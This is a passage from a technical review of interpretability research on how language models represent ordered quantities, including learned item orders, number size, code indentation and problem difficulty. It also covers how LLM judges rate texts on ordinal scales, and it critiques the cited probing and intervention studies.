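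The models may still represent size in ordinary text despite the lower score. A number in a paper may be a measurement, a probability or a software version, and the researchers suggest that models may represent these in different directions, which a single linear probe would miss. Hu and colleagues' finding that the scale moves between tasks is consistent with this. Scientific text is also more varied than a fixed prompt, and the probe was trained on only 4,000 examples.

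The papers therefore support a stored representation of approximate size, but the test did not look for the order of two numbers. All the comparison probes used prompts that ask for a comparison. The Qwen evidence also comes from prompts that request the order, and there the researchers could trace the computation from the two sizes to the answer. In the mixed-notation study, the smaller models' hidden states contain enough information to rank most pairs. This does not show that the models represent which number is larger, because that order may exist only in the probe's output.

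## Orders learned from pairs of neighbours

A river's length is correlated with its fame, and a number's size with its written digits. Researchers can study a learned order without such correlates by inventing the items and controlling what a model learns about them.

The standard task is transitive inference, which psychologists have long used with children and animals. Seven items, A to G, have a fixed order with A at the top. The model learns only the six pairs of neighbours: A is above B, B is above C, and so on. The researcher then asks about pairs the model has not seen, such as B and E.

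Pairs with an end item are easier, because A wins every comparison and G loses every one. With only three items, a child could answer that A is taller than C just by remembering that A is always the tall one. *Comparative Cognition Research Demonstrates the Similarity between Humans and Other Animals* explains that Bryant and Trabasso therefore tested young children with five rods of different lengths, so that they could ask about pairs without an end item. With seven items, 15 pairs are new to the model, and 6 of these contain neither A nor G. B and E each win once and lose once in training, so counting wins does not distinguish them.

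### A scale or a list of pairs

A model could learn the six pairs by giving each item a position on a scale or by memorising each pair separately. Theories of human transitive inference differ in a similar way. *Asymmetric reinforcement learning facilitates human inference of transitive relations* contrasts accounts in which people learn a value for each item with accounts based on explicit memory.

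Cheng and Lippl (2026), in *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization*, combine both possibilities in a simple mathematical model of a neural network. Its score for item j being above item k is:

score = r_j − r_k + t_jk

Here r_j and r_k are the ranks the network has learned for the two items, and t_jk is a memorised term for that pair, which is zero for pairs outside the training data. A positive score means that j is above k. A network that uses only ranks has to put B above E, because it has learned that r_B > r_C > r_D > r_E. A network that uses only memorised terms gives B and E a score of zero, so it has no basis for an answer.

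An exception to the order can show whether a network has stored only ranks or also something about individual pairs. Suppose the training data also include the statement that E is above C, although C is above D and D is above E. No set of ranks can satisfy all three statements. A network with ranks alone gives C, D and E the same rank and cannot learn the loop, so a network that gets all three pairs right must have stored something about individual pairs. Networks that combine ranks and memorised terms can learn the exception and still put B above F, but only under some conditions. Cheng and Lippl also fine-tuned pretrained language models on ordered relations. These models generalised to new pairs and made the kinds of mistakes the theory predicts.

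### A line in a small transformer

Singh (2026), in *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons*, looked directly for a learned scale. He used transformers, the type of network behind most language models, with one layer and about 50,000 weights. The items were 10, 15 or 20 meaningless tokens in a hidden order. He trained the models only on neighbouring pairs, in both directions, then tested them on all the other pairs.

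He examined each item's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it before the layer acts. The embeddings had no particular order at the start of training. In the best version of the model with 15 items, the items' positions along the direction in which the embeddings varied most correlated at 0.96 with their true ranks.

The timing links this line to generalisation. Accuracy on the training pairs reached its maximum almost at once. Accuracy on distant pairs rose later, together with the share of variation that lay along the line, and both peaked and then fell. Singh took his measurements at the peak, so they reflect the models' best performance.

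There is also a mathematical reason to expect a line. Suppose the model compares items by reading each embedding along one fixed direction, and that neighbours must be at least a distance γ apart in this reading. Training often includes weight decay, which pushes a model's weights towards zero. Any part of an embedding that lies off the chosen direction makes it larger without helping the comparison, so the smallest solution puts every item on a line. With N items numbered from the top, the positions are:

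position of item i = γ × ((N + 1)/2 − i)

For items A to G with γ = 1, the positions run from 3 for A to −3 for G. B is at 2 and E is at −1, so the model ranks B above E although it never saw that pair. Without weight decay, Singh's models did not form a line.

In the trained models, the gaps were wider at the ends of the line than in the middle. Singh attributes this to end items having only one neighbour, but his equations already include that and still give even spacing. Training would produce wider gaps at the ends if it balanced gap size against embedding size instead of enforcing a fixed minimum gap. Narrowing a gap in the middle brings several items closer to zero, while narrowing the gap between A and B can move only A.

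The argument assumes that the model reads items along a single direction. Singh did not alter the embeddings to test whether it does.

#### Digits, months and sizes

Singh then looked for similar lines in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a pretrained language model. He gave it the ten digits, the twelve months and a set of size words from "tiny" to "gigantic", each by itself. Any order in the resulting hidden states would be evidence of a stored representation.

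The digits correlated at 0.81 with their true order, but only along the second main direction, because 0 was far from the other digits on the first. The size words were also in a recognisable order, with words for small things at one end and "enormous" and "gigantic" at the other. The correlation for months was only 0.41.

Singh attributes the weak result for months to the calendar being cyclical, with December next to January. But he looked for the best match among the first three directions, and with twelve items chance alone would give a correlation of about 0.4. The months may have no order along these directions, and searching for a circle would test his explanation better. The directions for digits, months and sizes were nearly at right angles to one another, so the model did not seem to have one general direction for order. These results are correlational and come from a single model.

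### The symbolic distance effect

People and animals usually compare items more easily when they are far apart in an order than when they are close together. Psychologists call this the symbolic distance effect. Singh's small transformers showed it even when they answered every question correctly. Their confidence, measured as the gap between the scores for the right and wrong answers, rose with the distance between the items.

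A stored line can explain the effect. Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, describe the comparison as a difference between two ranks plus random noise:

chance of a correct answer = Φ(d / σ)

Here d is the number of steps between the items, σ is the size of the noise, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 3, accuracy is 63 per cent for neighbours, 84 per cent for items three steps apart and 98 per cent for items six steps apart.

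A noisy comparison of any graded cue also produces the effect, so the effect does not prove that a model has a stored line. For example, a model might judge population by fame alone. The more populous of two countries is usually the more famous when their populations are far apart, but often is not when their populations are similar. If the difference in fame equals the difference in population rank, d, plus a random error of size σ, the model's accuracy is again Φ(d / σ). The error comes from the mismatch between fame and population, and the model has no population ranks. A model that works out values on demand, with some error, would also show the effect.

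The absence of the effect also does not show that a model lacks an order. *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that GPT-3 was more certain about distant pairs than close ones when it compared animals whose names the researchers matched for frequency. The effect was absent for letters of the alphabet and reversed for months.

In *Emergent neural dynamics and geometry for generalization in a transitive inference task*, Kay, Biderman and colleagues (2024) trained networks that all answered the new pairs correctly but reached different internal solutions, so even perfect generalisation does not show which method a network uses.

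### Orders in the weights and orders in the prompt

A model can learn an order gradually and store it in its weights, or it can receive the order in the prompt. In *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models*, Geerts, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared the two in transformers with two attention layers. Each order consisted of seven images of handwritten characters.

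In one version, the order stayed the same throughout training and the prompt contained only irrelevant pairs, so the model had to store the order in its weights. In the other, each prompt had a new order and listed all the neighbouring pairs with their answers. In both versions, the training questions were only about neighbours.

The models with a fixed order generalised to every distance and did better on distant pairs. In the final hidden states, pairs lay along the main direction in order of how far apart their items were. The models with a new order in each prompt learned to answer questions about neighbours almost perfectly, but performed at chance on new pairs without an end item.

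#### The copying mechanism

These models had learned to copy. Suppose the prompt lists the pair "C, D" followed by its answer, "higher", and later asks about "C, D". The mechanism has two steps:

- In the first layer, an attention head at each answer brings in information from the pair just before it. The hidden state at "higher" then also identifies the pair C and D.
- In the second layer, other attention heads find the answer whose pair matches the question, and copy it.

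Researchers call the heads in the second layer induction heads. The mechanism gives the right answer for every neighbouring pair but has nothing to copy for B and E. To test whether the model used this mechanism, Geerts and colleagues removed all but two of the second-layer heads, keeping one that was essential and one other. The more strongly the other head attended to the matching answer, the better the model performed.

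Copying was a reasonable solution, because the training questions never required anything else. Geerts and colleagues therefore treat the result as a difference in what models tend to learn, and not as a limit on what they can do. Two changes to the training made the models generalise:

| Training | New pairs without an end item | Better on distant pairs? |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed order, questions about neighbours | Above chance | Yes |
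| New order in each prompt, questions about neighbours | Chance | No |
| New order in each prompt, questions about all pairs | Above chance | No |
| Linear regression problems, then tested on orders in the prompt | Above chance | Yes |

Each linear regression prompt contained examples of inputs and outputs related by a new set of weights, and the model had to predict another output. A model that solves such problems can treat each item's rank as a weight to estimate from the pairs in the prompt. Geerts and colleagues found no induction heads in the model trained on these problems, and its hidden states arranged pairs by distance, much like those of the model with a fixed order. A model can therefore build a scale on demand from a prompt if its earlier training has prepared it to.

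They also gave pretrained language models 20-item puzzles and told them to imagine the items on a number line or on a circle. Every model except the smallest got more answers right with the number line than with the circle, especially when the order in the prompt contradicted real sizes. This is only indirect evidence about hidden states, because the instruction to imagine a circle might simply confuse a model.

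#### Working through the prompt step by step

A model can also answer a question about B and E by following the chain from B to C to D to E. Longer chains have more steps that can fail, so accuracy should fall with distance, which is the reverse of the symbolic distance effect. Suppose a model needs one step for each unit of distance, is equally likely to have time for one, two, three, four or five steps, and guesses if it runs out of time. Its accuracy is then 90 per cent at distance 2 and 60 per cent at distance 5.

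Russin and colleagues tested this prediction in people and in language models. Forty people learned an order of seven images, then answered questions about it from memory and about new orders shown on the screen. Their accuracy rose with distance for the order they had learned and fell with distance for the new ones.

The language models had 1 billion to 70 billion weights. They compared familiar items, such as countries by population, with no relevant information in the prompt. They also compared people's heights after reading ten statements about neighbours in an invented order. When answering directly, 15 of the 18 models were more accurate on distant pairs than on close pairs for familiar items, but less accurate on distant pairs for the invented orders.

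The fall in accuracy with distance does not show that the models followed a chain, because the prompt states the answer for every neighbouring pair and a model that could only copy would also do best at distance 1. The results with written reasoning are more convincing. In 18 of 19 models, approaching the model's best accuracy on the invented orders took more reasoning as distance increased. Russin and colleagues note that earlier studies found the ordinary distance effect in language models even when the order was in the prompt, so the pattern is not universal.

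When the prompt reversed a real order, for example by stating that less populous states had more people, the models often followed the order they had learned in training instead. Direct answers were more accurate with the real order than with the reversed one in 81 of 110 combinations of model and kind of item. Reasoning improved accuracy on the reversed orders in 98 of the 110.

#### Removing one method at a time

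Russin and colleagues then intervened on transformers they had trained from scratch. They found the direction in the hidden states that tracked an item's rank in a frequent order and erased it at every layer. Accuracy on questions about the stored order fell substantially, but accuracy when the models reasoned through an order in the prompt stayed about the same. Removing two attention heads that attended to the statements in the prompt had the opposite effect.

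This is strong evidence of a dedicated representation. The items were arbitrary tokens, so fame or word meaning could not explain the direction's success. Erasing the direction also impaired the judgements that should depend on rank.

The same interventions had similar effects in Qwen3-32B. Erasing the direction for the population of US states made the model worse at comparing states from memory. Removing 32 of its 4,096 attention heads mainly affected its reasoning about orders in the prompt. The evidence for a dedicated representation is weaker here, because populous states also tend to be famous and the erased direction may have encoded fame as well as population.

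Whether a transformer stores an order depends partly on how consistently that order appears in its training data. Russin and colleagues trained networks on 100 conflicting orders of the same items, with a cue in each prompt identifying the order. When all the orders were equally common, the networks were good at using new orders given in the prompt but poor at recalling the training orders. When a few orders dominated, the reverse was true. Between these extremes, the same network could do both. By this account, a language model should store the order of common objects by size, which stays the same from text to text, and work out the order of invented people by height when a puzzle describes them.

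### Brackets, indentation, tables and numbers

Text contains other orders that a model may need to track. Gurnee and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the number of characters in a line of text along a curve. Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, looked for similar structures in two Gemma-2 models and Qwen3-4B. They studied how deeply brackets are nested, how far a line of Python code is indented, the row and column of a cell in a table, and the order of magnitude of a number in web text.

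For each value, such as an indentation of two levels, they averaged the hidden states of the tokens with that value, then counted the directions needed to account for 90 per cent of the variation among these averages. If one direction is enough, the averages lie close to a line or a gentle curve. They also trained linear probes to predict the value at individual tokens. The ranges in the table cover the three models.

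| Quantity | Best probe score on new data | Directions needed |
|---|---|---|
| Table column | 98.3–99.6% correct | 1 |
| Bracket depth | 52.5–57.3% correct | 1 |
| Indentation | 94.3–94.7% correct | 2–3 |
| Table row | 74.6–82.1% correct | 1–4 |
| Order of magnitude | 54–69% of variation explained | 4–5 |

Table columns have the clearest one-dimensional code. Indentation is nearly as easy to read but usually uses more directions. In Qwen's middle layers, though, the averages for indentation and table rows lie close to a single line. The averages for numbers have no clear order, which fits Yuchi and colleagues' finding that a number's size is harder to read in real documents than in fixed prompts.

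The single direction found for brackets is not clear evidence of a graded code for depth, because a code that only distinguished "outside all brackets" from "inside some" would also need just one direction. In the smaller Gemma model, the average for depth 0 was far from the others, while those for depths 2 to 10 were nearly identical in direction. A few features of the hidden states did rise steadily with depth, which is some evidence of a graded code. But the probe was at least 99 per cent correct on its training data and only a little over half correct on new data, so much of what it learned did not generalise.

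Bassi and Tomar suggest that a quantity gets a one-dimensional code when the model can determine it from the token itself, and a more complex one when the model has to combine information from several places. This explanation is doubtful for brackets and columns, because the same closing bracket can appear at any depth and a cell's column depends on how many cells come before it in the row. Bassi and Tomar call their classification tentative because it is based on only four tasks.

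#### What the interventions establish

Bassi and Tomar also patched the hidden states, replacing a token's position along the three main directions for a quantity with that of a token with a different value. For table columns in the smaller Gemma model, this lowered the probe's accuracy from 91.9 to 18.1 per cent. Doing the same along three random directions had almost no effect. The drops were also large for brackets, indentation and table rows in all three models. The results for numbers are harder to interpret, because some of those probes failed on new data even before patching.

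These experiments show that the information the probe reads is concentrated in a few directions, but not that the model uses it. The researchers measured the patch's effect on the probe, not on the model's output. The patch changes the value the probe reads, so it is unsurprising that the probe's accuracy falls. To test whether the model uses the information, researchers could check whether the patch makes the model close the wrong number of brackets or indent the next line of code incorrectly.

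## Judging how hard a problem is

A model can solve a problem without saying how hard it is, but its hidden states may still contain an estimate of difficulty. Researchers can look for one after the model has read the problem and before it starts to answer. Unlike the length of a river, difficulty depends on who is solving the problem. A problem that defeats most pupils may be easy for a model, or the reverse, so researchers can look for both a ranking by difficulty for pupils and a ranking by difficulty for the model.

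### Difficulty for people and difficulty for a model

Exam designers estimate difficulty with item response theory, which infers the ability of each person and the difficulty of each problem from a large set of results. In its simplest version, the Rasch model:

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A pupil whose ability equals the difficulty of a problem solves it half the time, and one whose ability is one unit higher solves it 73 per cent of the time. Researchers measure how hard a problem is for a particular model by having the model answer it many times and calculating the share of correct answers.

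They usually compare two such orders with Spearman's rank correlation. If there are no ties, it is:

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of problems and d is the difference between a problem's two ranks. Suppose pupils' results rank five problems P, Q, R, S, T from easiest to hardest, and a probe ranks them P, R, Q, S, T. Q and R are each one place out, so Σd² is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. If the probe had swapped Q and S instead, each would be two places out, Σd² would be 8, and the correlation would be 0.6. A perfect match gives 1, a reversed order gives −1, and unrelated orders give about 0.

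Humans and models only partly agree on which problems are hard. Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, ranked problems by how many of eight models failed them. The rank correlation with human difficulty was 0.54 for problems from the American Mathematics Competitions and 0.35 for HARP, another mathematics benchmark. When they split the models into two groups of four, the groups' rankings correlated at 0.85 for the competition problems and 0.52 for HARP, so the models agreed with one another more than with people. Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026), in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, estimated difficulty by fitting a Rasch model to the results of 32 language models. Their estimates correlated with human labels at 0.55 for programming problems and 0.42 for mathematics.

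### Reading human difficulty from hidden states

Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, trained linear probes for difficulty on 60 models with between 0.5 and 72 billion weights. The problems came from three parts of Easy2Hard-Bench, a collection with standardised difficulty scores. They prompted each model to solve each problem and saved the hidden states at every layer for the few tokens between the problem and the answer that mark the start of the model's turn. They trained each probe on four fifths of the problems and tested it on the rest, repeating this until every problem had been in a test set.

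| Problems | Source of the difficulty scores | Best rank correlation | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMC mathematics | Students' results | 0.88 | 0.82–0.88 |
| Codeforces programming | Contestants' results | 0.81 | 0.52–0.81 |
| GSM8K school arithmetic | Language models' results | 0.58 | 0.37–0.58 |

Probes worked slightly better on larger models. On the researchers' fitted curves, a tenfold increase in the number of weights shrinks the gap to perfect correlation by about 10 per cent for AMC, 14 per cent for Codeforces and 5 per cent for GSM8K. But the probe on Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B, one of the smallest models, already reached a correlation of 0.84 on AMC, so ranking contest problems well evidently does not require much ability to solve them.

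Lugoloobi and Russell conclude that models encode how hard problems are for humans better than how hard they are for language models. Their data cannot establish this, because the human and model scores cover different problems. The model scores are for GSM8K, which contains only elementary arithmetic, and problems of similar difficulty are harder to rank whether the scores come from humans or models. The correlations are also somewhat too high, because the researchers picked the best layer and token for each model using the same tests that they report.

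### What the hidden states add to the text

Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) addressed both problems in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*. They used AMC problems for both kinds of difficulty, chose the layer and token on separate validation problems, and tested each probe once on 2,975 others. To measure how hard each problem was for a model, they had the Qwen models answer it 50 times and GPT-OSS-20B, which has three settings for how long it reasons, answer it five times.

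They also trained two text-only baselines, one using word frequencies and one using only the problem's word count. The table shows each probe's rank correlation and its lead over the two baselines.

| Model | Property | Probe | Lead over word frequencies | Lead over length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Human difficulty | 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Human difficulty | 0.87 | 0.15 | 0.72 |
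| GPT-OSS-20B, low effort | Human difficulty | 0.84 | 0.10 | 0.69 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium | Human difficulty | 0.83 | 0.09 | 0.68 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high | Human difficulty | 0.83 | 0.09 | 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Own success rate | 0.64 | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Own success rate | 0.64 | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low effort | Own success rate | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium | Own success rate | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
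| GPT-OSS-20B, high | Own success rate | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.21 |

The probe's lead over length is large because length hardly predicts human difficulty (a correlation of 0.15). Word frequencies predict it much better, with a correlation of 0.72 to 0.74, so the probe's 0.85 is only about 0.1 higher. The probes for the model's own success are less accurate but improve slightly more on predictions from the text.

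These leads are evidence against the idea that the probe reads only vocabulary. They might shrink against a better baseline, because this one learned from a few hundred problems, while the hidden states come from a model trained on a vast amount of text. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), for example, a probe used hidden states from early in a model's reasoning to predict whether the eventual answer would be correct, and reached an AUC of 0.758 against 0.515 for surface features. But across questions, the hidden states did not beat a fine-tuned language model that read only the visible text. That baseline is demanding, since such a model may itself estimate how much effort a problem needs. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, hidden states added at most about 3 percentage points to predictions of whether an answer would be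 correct, once the baseline included the question's broad category of difficulty.

#### More reasoning, less agreement with people

As GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning effort rose from low to high, its accuracy on the AMC problems rose from 60 to 84 per cent. The score of the probe for human difficulty barely changed, while the score of the probe for the model's own success fell from 0.58 to 0.40. Lugoloobi and colleagues interpret this fall as the success signal becoming harder to read when the model reasons for longer.

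A simpler explanation may be that the problems were harder to rank by difficulty. The word-frequency baseline fell by about as much as the probe, from 0.42 to 0.25, so the probe's lead barely changed. When a model solves most problems, its success rates differ less between them, and five attempts per problem measure those differences poorly. If the model solves a problem 80 per cent of the time, it has a 33 per cent chance of solving it in all five attempts and a 26 per cent chance of solving it three times or fewer.

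The divergence between the two orders is better supported. The own-success probe's correlation with human difficulty fell from about 0.65 at low effort to about 0.45 at high effort. At every effort level, the probe's readings also predicted GPT-OSS-20B's failures better than human difficulty did. But as effort rose, the length of the model's reasoning followed human difficulty more closely. The model wrote more about problems that people find hard even when it could solve them reliably, so a long chain of reasoning is a poor sign that it is likely to fail.

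### Interventions on difficulty

Lugoloobi and Russell tested whether the difficulty direction affects behaviour by steering Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B while it solved 500 mathematics problems. Steering towards "easy" made the model's answers shorter and more accurate, and led it to write more code. Steering towards "hard" mostly lowered accuracy on medium and hard problems. In one example, the unsteered model repeated a fragment of a word until it reached its length limit, while the steered model wrote code and found the right answer.

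This shows that the direction influences how the model writes, but the model may not be treating the problem as easier, because a direction that discourages repetition or encourages code would have the same effect. Steering with random directions of equal size would be a useful comparison, as would asking the steered model which of two problems is harder.

The researchers also followed the same model through reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for correct answers. Its accuracy rose from 64.7 to 76.2 per cent. The AMC probes stayed stable or improved, while the GSM8K probes became up to 50 per cent worse in the early and middle layers. Even with the overall trend removed, versions of the model with better AMC probes tended to be more accurate. The analysis covers a single training run, and successive versions of one model are so alike that they provide much less evidence than the same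 number of separate models.

Lee, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models*, looked for the model components that represent difficulty. They trained a probe to estimate difficulty from the last token of problems in DeepMath, which people have graded for difficulty. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the probe's average estimate rose from 2.7 for level 3 problems to 9.6 for level 9. They also identified four attention heads in the last layer that lower the estimate on hard problems and four that raise it. Weakening the first group and strengthening the second raised the average estimate for level 5 problems from 5.0 to 6.3.

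That result is partly circular, because the researchers had chosen the heads for their effect on the same probe. They therefore repeated the test with a probe trained on separate data. In Qwen, a change intended to make problems look easier lowered the probe's reading by 0.14, but the same change to random heads lowered it by 0.37. The method did better in a distilled DeepSeek model, where the figures were 0.65 and 0.07. Making problems look harder lengthened Llama's answers by 267 tokens on average, but in the DeepSeek model the same change gave shorter answers than a change to comparable heads. Gjølbye and colleagues also moved hidden states along a difficulty direction and found no consistent effect on the path those states took during the answer.

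None of these interventions measured a judgement of difficulty. Even where the probes are accurate, it remains uncertain whether models have a dedicated representation of difficulty.

### What models say when asked

Models are much less reliable at judging how hard a problem is for people. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) found that models' estimates often did not match students' results and agreed more with one another than with those results. Larger models were not consistently better. In *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026), which used items from a reading and writing test, every model struggled to recognise hard items, and GPT 5.4 tended to underestimate difficulty. *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs* (2026) found that estimates for ENEM, Brazil's national school exam, are useful for a first screening but not yet reliable by themselves.

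Task framing also affects how well models judge difficulty. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) cites an experiment by Raina and Gales on 658 reading-comprehension questions. Asking ChatGPT-3.5 which of two questions was harder produced a ranking that correlated at 0.404 with true difficulty, compared with 0.183 when it rated each question separately. A low score for stated difficulty may therefore reflect the rating scale as much as the model.

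These figures and the probes' 0.88 come from different problems and mostly different models. The probes also had the advantage of training on labelled examples, as in Choo and colleagues' comparison. The difference between the figures therefore doesn't show that models represent a problem's difficulty but cannot report it, though Lugoloobi and Russell suggest something close to this.

Predictions of a model's own success show a similar gap. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained probes on trivia questions, and the probes predicted success on other sets of factual questions better than the models' stated confidence did. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026), models' stated confidence had a correlation of only 0.04 with their accuracy before fine-tuning. The correlation was 0.73 after fine-tuning, but the researchers then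 read confidence with a linear probe, so the method of measurement had changed as well. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that stated confidence improves slightly once a model has answered, which suggests that some of the relevant information only appears while the model works on the problem.

The consistency of a model's answers can also indicate how hard a problem is, even when the model does not state it. Bao and colleagues rewrote each problem in seven ways without changing its meaning, for example by translating it into Chinese or presenting it as a dialogue, and counted how often the answers agreed. For one problem about complex numbers, Qwen3-8B answered E twice, A three times and gave no usable answer twice, so only 4 of the 21 pairs of answers matched. Across the AMC problems, inconsistency correlated at 0.56 with the share of other models that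 failed. The correlation was almost as high (0.55) among problems the model had originally answered correctly.

### Topic, source and style

A probe could rank contest problems well even if the model doesn't estimate how much work they require. The AMC sets separate papers for different age groups, and a problem about logarithms is more likely to come from a paper for older pupils. Within a paper, harder problems tend to come later. A model that has seen a problem in training might associate it with its place in the contest, and even an unfamiliar problem might have the style of a final question. Word frequencies would capture some of these cues, but hidden states could capture them better.

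Lee and colleagues applied their DeepMath probe, without retraining it, to 500 problems from another collection, MATH. For Qwen, the correlation with the human difficulty levels was 0.47 overall and averaged 0.49 within each of seven subjects, so the probe was not just telling subjects apart. On DeepMath itself, though, the correlation for Qwen fell from 0.85 to 0.10 after the researchers controlled for prompt length, topic and the model's uncertainty about its first token. It fell from 0.87 to 0.43 for the DeepSeek model and from 0.82 to 0.29 for Llama.

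The drop means that most of the original correlation is compatible with other explanations, but it does not prove that the probes detect topic rather than difficulty. The analysis applied all three controls at once, so their separate effects are unknown, and some topics do require more work. A model's uncertainty may also result from its estimate of difficulty, in which case controlling for uncertainty removes part of what the probe should detect.

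Tests on new data sets also rule out some shortcuts. In Lugoloobi and colleagues' study, a probe trained to predict Qwen2.5-Math-7B's success on MATH reached an AUC of 0.72 on GSM8K, close to the 0.77 of a probe trained on GSM8K. A probe for a distilled DeepSeek model scored 0.52 on the same test, barely better than guessing. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) uses a stricter design for planning problems. It holds out every problem of one type, trains the probe on the other types, and compares it with baselines that use only the problem's type or simple features.

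#### An experiment that would exclude these cues

A more decisive test would change the work and keep everything else the same. Consider two questions:

- What is the remainder when 7^100 is divided by 6?
- What is the remainder when 7^100 is divided by 9?

Two problems can have the same topic, style and length but differ in difficulty, such as finding the remainder when 7¹⁰⁰ is divided by 6 and when it is divided by 9. Dividing by 6 takes one step, because 7 leaves a remainder of 1 and so does every power of 7. Dividing by 9 requires finding that the remainders repeat in the cycle 7, 4, 1, and then that the hundredth is 7. Researchers could train a probe only on ordinary problems and then test it on several hundred such pairs, using pupils' results to confirm which problem in each pair is harder. If the probe detects only topic, source or style, it should do no better than chance at picking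 the harder problem.

It is just as important to test the opposite change. Researchers could rewrite an easy exercise in the style of a contest's last question, or present a hard one as homework, without altering the work required. A probe for difficulty should give nearly the same reading for both versions of a problem. Bao and colleagues' rewritten problems and the descriptions in *What Makes Something Hard(er)?* (2026) would be good starting points. Those descriptions predict difficulty from the operations a task demands, such as calculations that feed into later ones.

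Even a probe that passed both tests would not show whether the model stores an estimate of difficulty by default. The prompts in these studies tell the model to solve the problem, and an estimate of difficulty is useful for that. To test for a default estimate, researchers would have to put the same pairs into a text that only quotes them, such as a list of questions to be printed or translated.

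## Rating texts on a scale

Researchers can use pupils' results to tell which of two problems is harder, but they have no such record for which of two summaries is clearer. They usually take people's ratings as the standard, although people often disagree. Because human ratings are expensive, researchers increasingly ask a language model, called a judge, to rate texts instead. As with rivers, the judge may use a stored value, on-demand computation or surface features such as vocabulary.

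### One text, a pair or a list

*A Zero-shot Explainable Doctor Ranking Framework with Large Language Models* (2025) describes three main ways of ranking texts with a model:

- Pointwise: the model scores each text by itself, and the researcher sorts the texts by score.
- Pairwise: the model chooses the better of two texts, and the researcher combines the choices into a ranking.
- Listwise: the model receives several texts together and puts them in order.

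The same model can order the same texts differently in each format. Pointwise scores often tie. Pairwise choices can be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, so researchers have to fit scores to them (the section on choosing between tasks explains how). When the model ranks a list, its judgement of one text can depend on the others.

*Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared the formats on tasks where a model assigns each text one of several ordered labels, for example from "very negative" to "very positive". The study used Qwen3-8B and three collections of reviews and social media posts. The table shows the change from pointwise labelling.

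| Format | Share of labels exactly right | Rank correlation with the true labels |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | −8.9 points | −0.06 |
| Listwise, direct | −27.6 points | −0.73 |
| Listwise, based on comparisons | −0.7 points | +0.06 |

A correlation cannot exceed 1, so a fall of 0.73 leaves at most 0.27. With the direct list format, the model therefore lost most of the order it could produce one text at a time. This comparison covers only one model, with 8 billion parameters, so other models may behave differently.

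### Position effects

Wang and colleagues also tested ten larger models on 200 sentences from film reviews, each with five possible labels. The prompt contained 25 labelled examples. They made three changes that should not affect the answer. They reversed the numbering, so that 1 meant "very positive" instead of "very negative", and relabelled the examples to match. They changed the order of the examples. They also moved some or all of the examples from before the sentence to after it. The table shows how often the model's label changed in meaning.

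| Change to the prompt | Least affected model | Most affected model |
|---|---|---|
| Numbering reversed | 8.5% (GPT-5.4) | 19.5% (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Llama 4 Maverick) |
| Examples reordered | 10.0% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 33.0% (Llama 4 Maverick) |
| Examples moved | 13.5% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 61.5% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |

The rows are not directly comparable because reversing the numbering involves two prompts, while the other tests involve more and count a sentence if any prompt changes its label. But some effects are clearly large. Putting all the examples after the sentence lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy by 26 points.

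Wang and colleagues report that all 30 rates are significantly above zero, but this is a weak test because the interval they use excludes zero whenever a single label changes. Their comparison with random variation is more informative. They let the models sample their answers, as deployed models usually do, and ran the same prompt twice, which changed up to 16 per cent of labels. In six of the ten models, reversing the numbering changed significantly more labels than repeating the prompt did.

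These results resemble the effect of order of mention when models compare rivers or countries. A model could still have a stable value for how positive a sentence is. To answer, it has to convert any such value into a digit using the numbering in the prompt, and the error may occur there.

Cutting the number of labels from five to three raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 25 points and made its labels more stable under every change. Part of this gain is automatic, because a switch from "negative" to "very negative" can no longer occur once the two labels are merged.

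### Longer scales

A scale with more levels should allow finer distinctions, but a model may not use the extra levels. Gao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *More Choices, Fewer Decisions*, studied nine models that give a probability to each label on a supplied list and never write out a verdict. The researchers took the most probable label as the model's decision and measured how many labels it effectively used:

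effective number of labels = e^H, where H = −Σ p_k ln p_k

Here p_k is the share of decisions that went to label k. A model that uses five labels equally often has an effective number of 5. If it gives 70 per cent of texts one label, 20 per cent another and 10 per cent a third, the effective number is 2.2.

Across 36 collections with ordered labels, the models' effective number of labels was 60 to 76 per cent of the figure for the correct labels. For four collections with unordered labels, such as topics, it was 87 to 102 per cent. Difficulty could explain much of this difference. One model, JEV 1.13, was right on 84 per cent of the unordered items and 38 per cent of the ordered ones, and a model that is nearly always right has to use each label about as often as it occurs.

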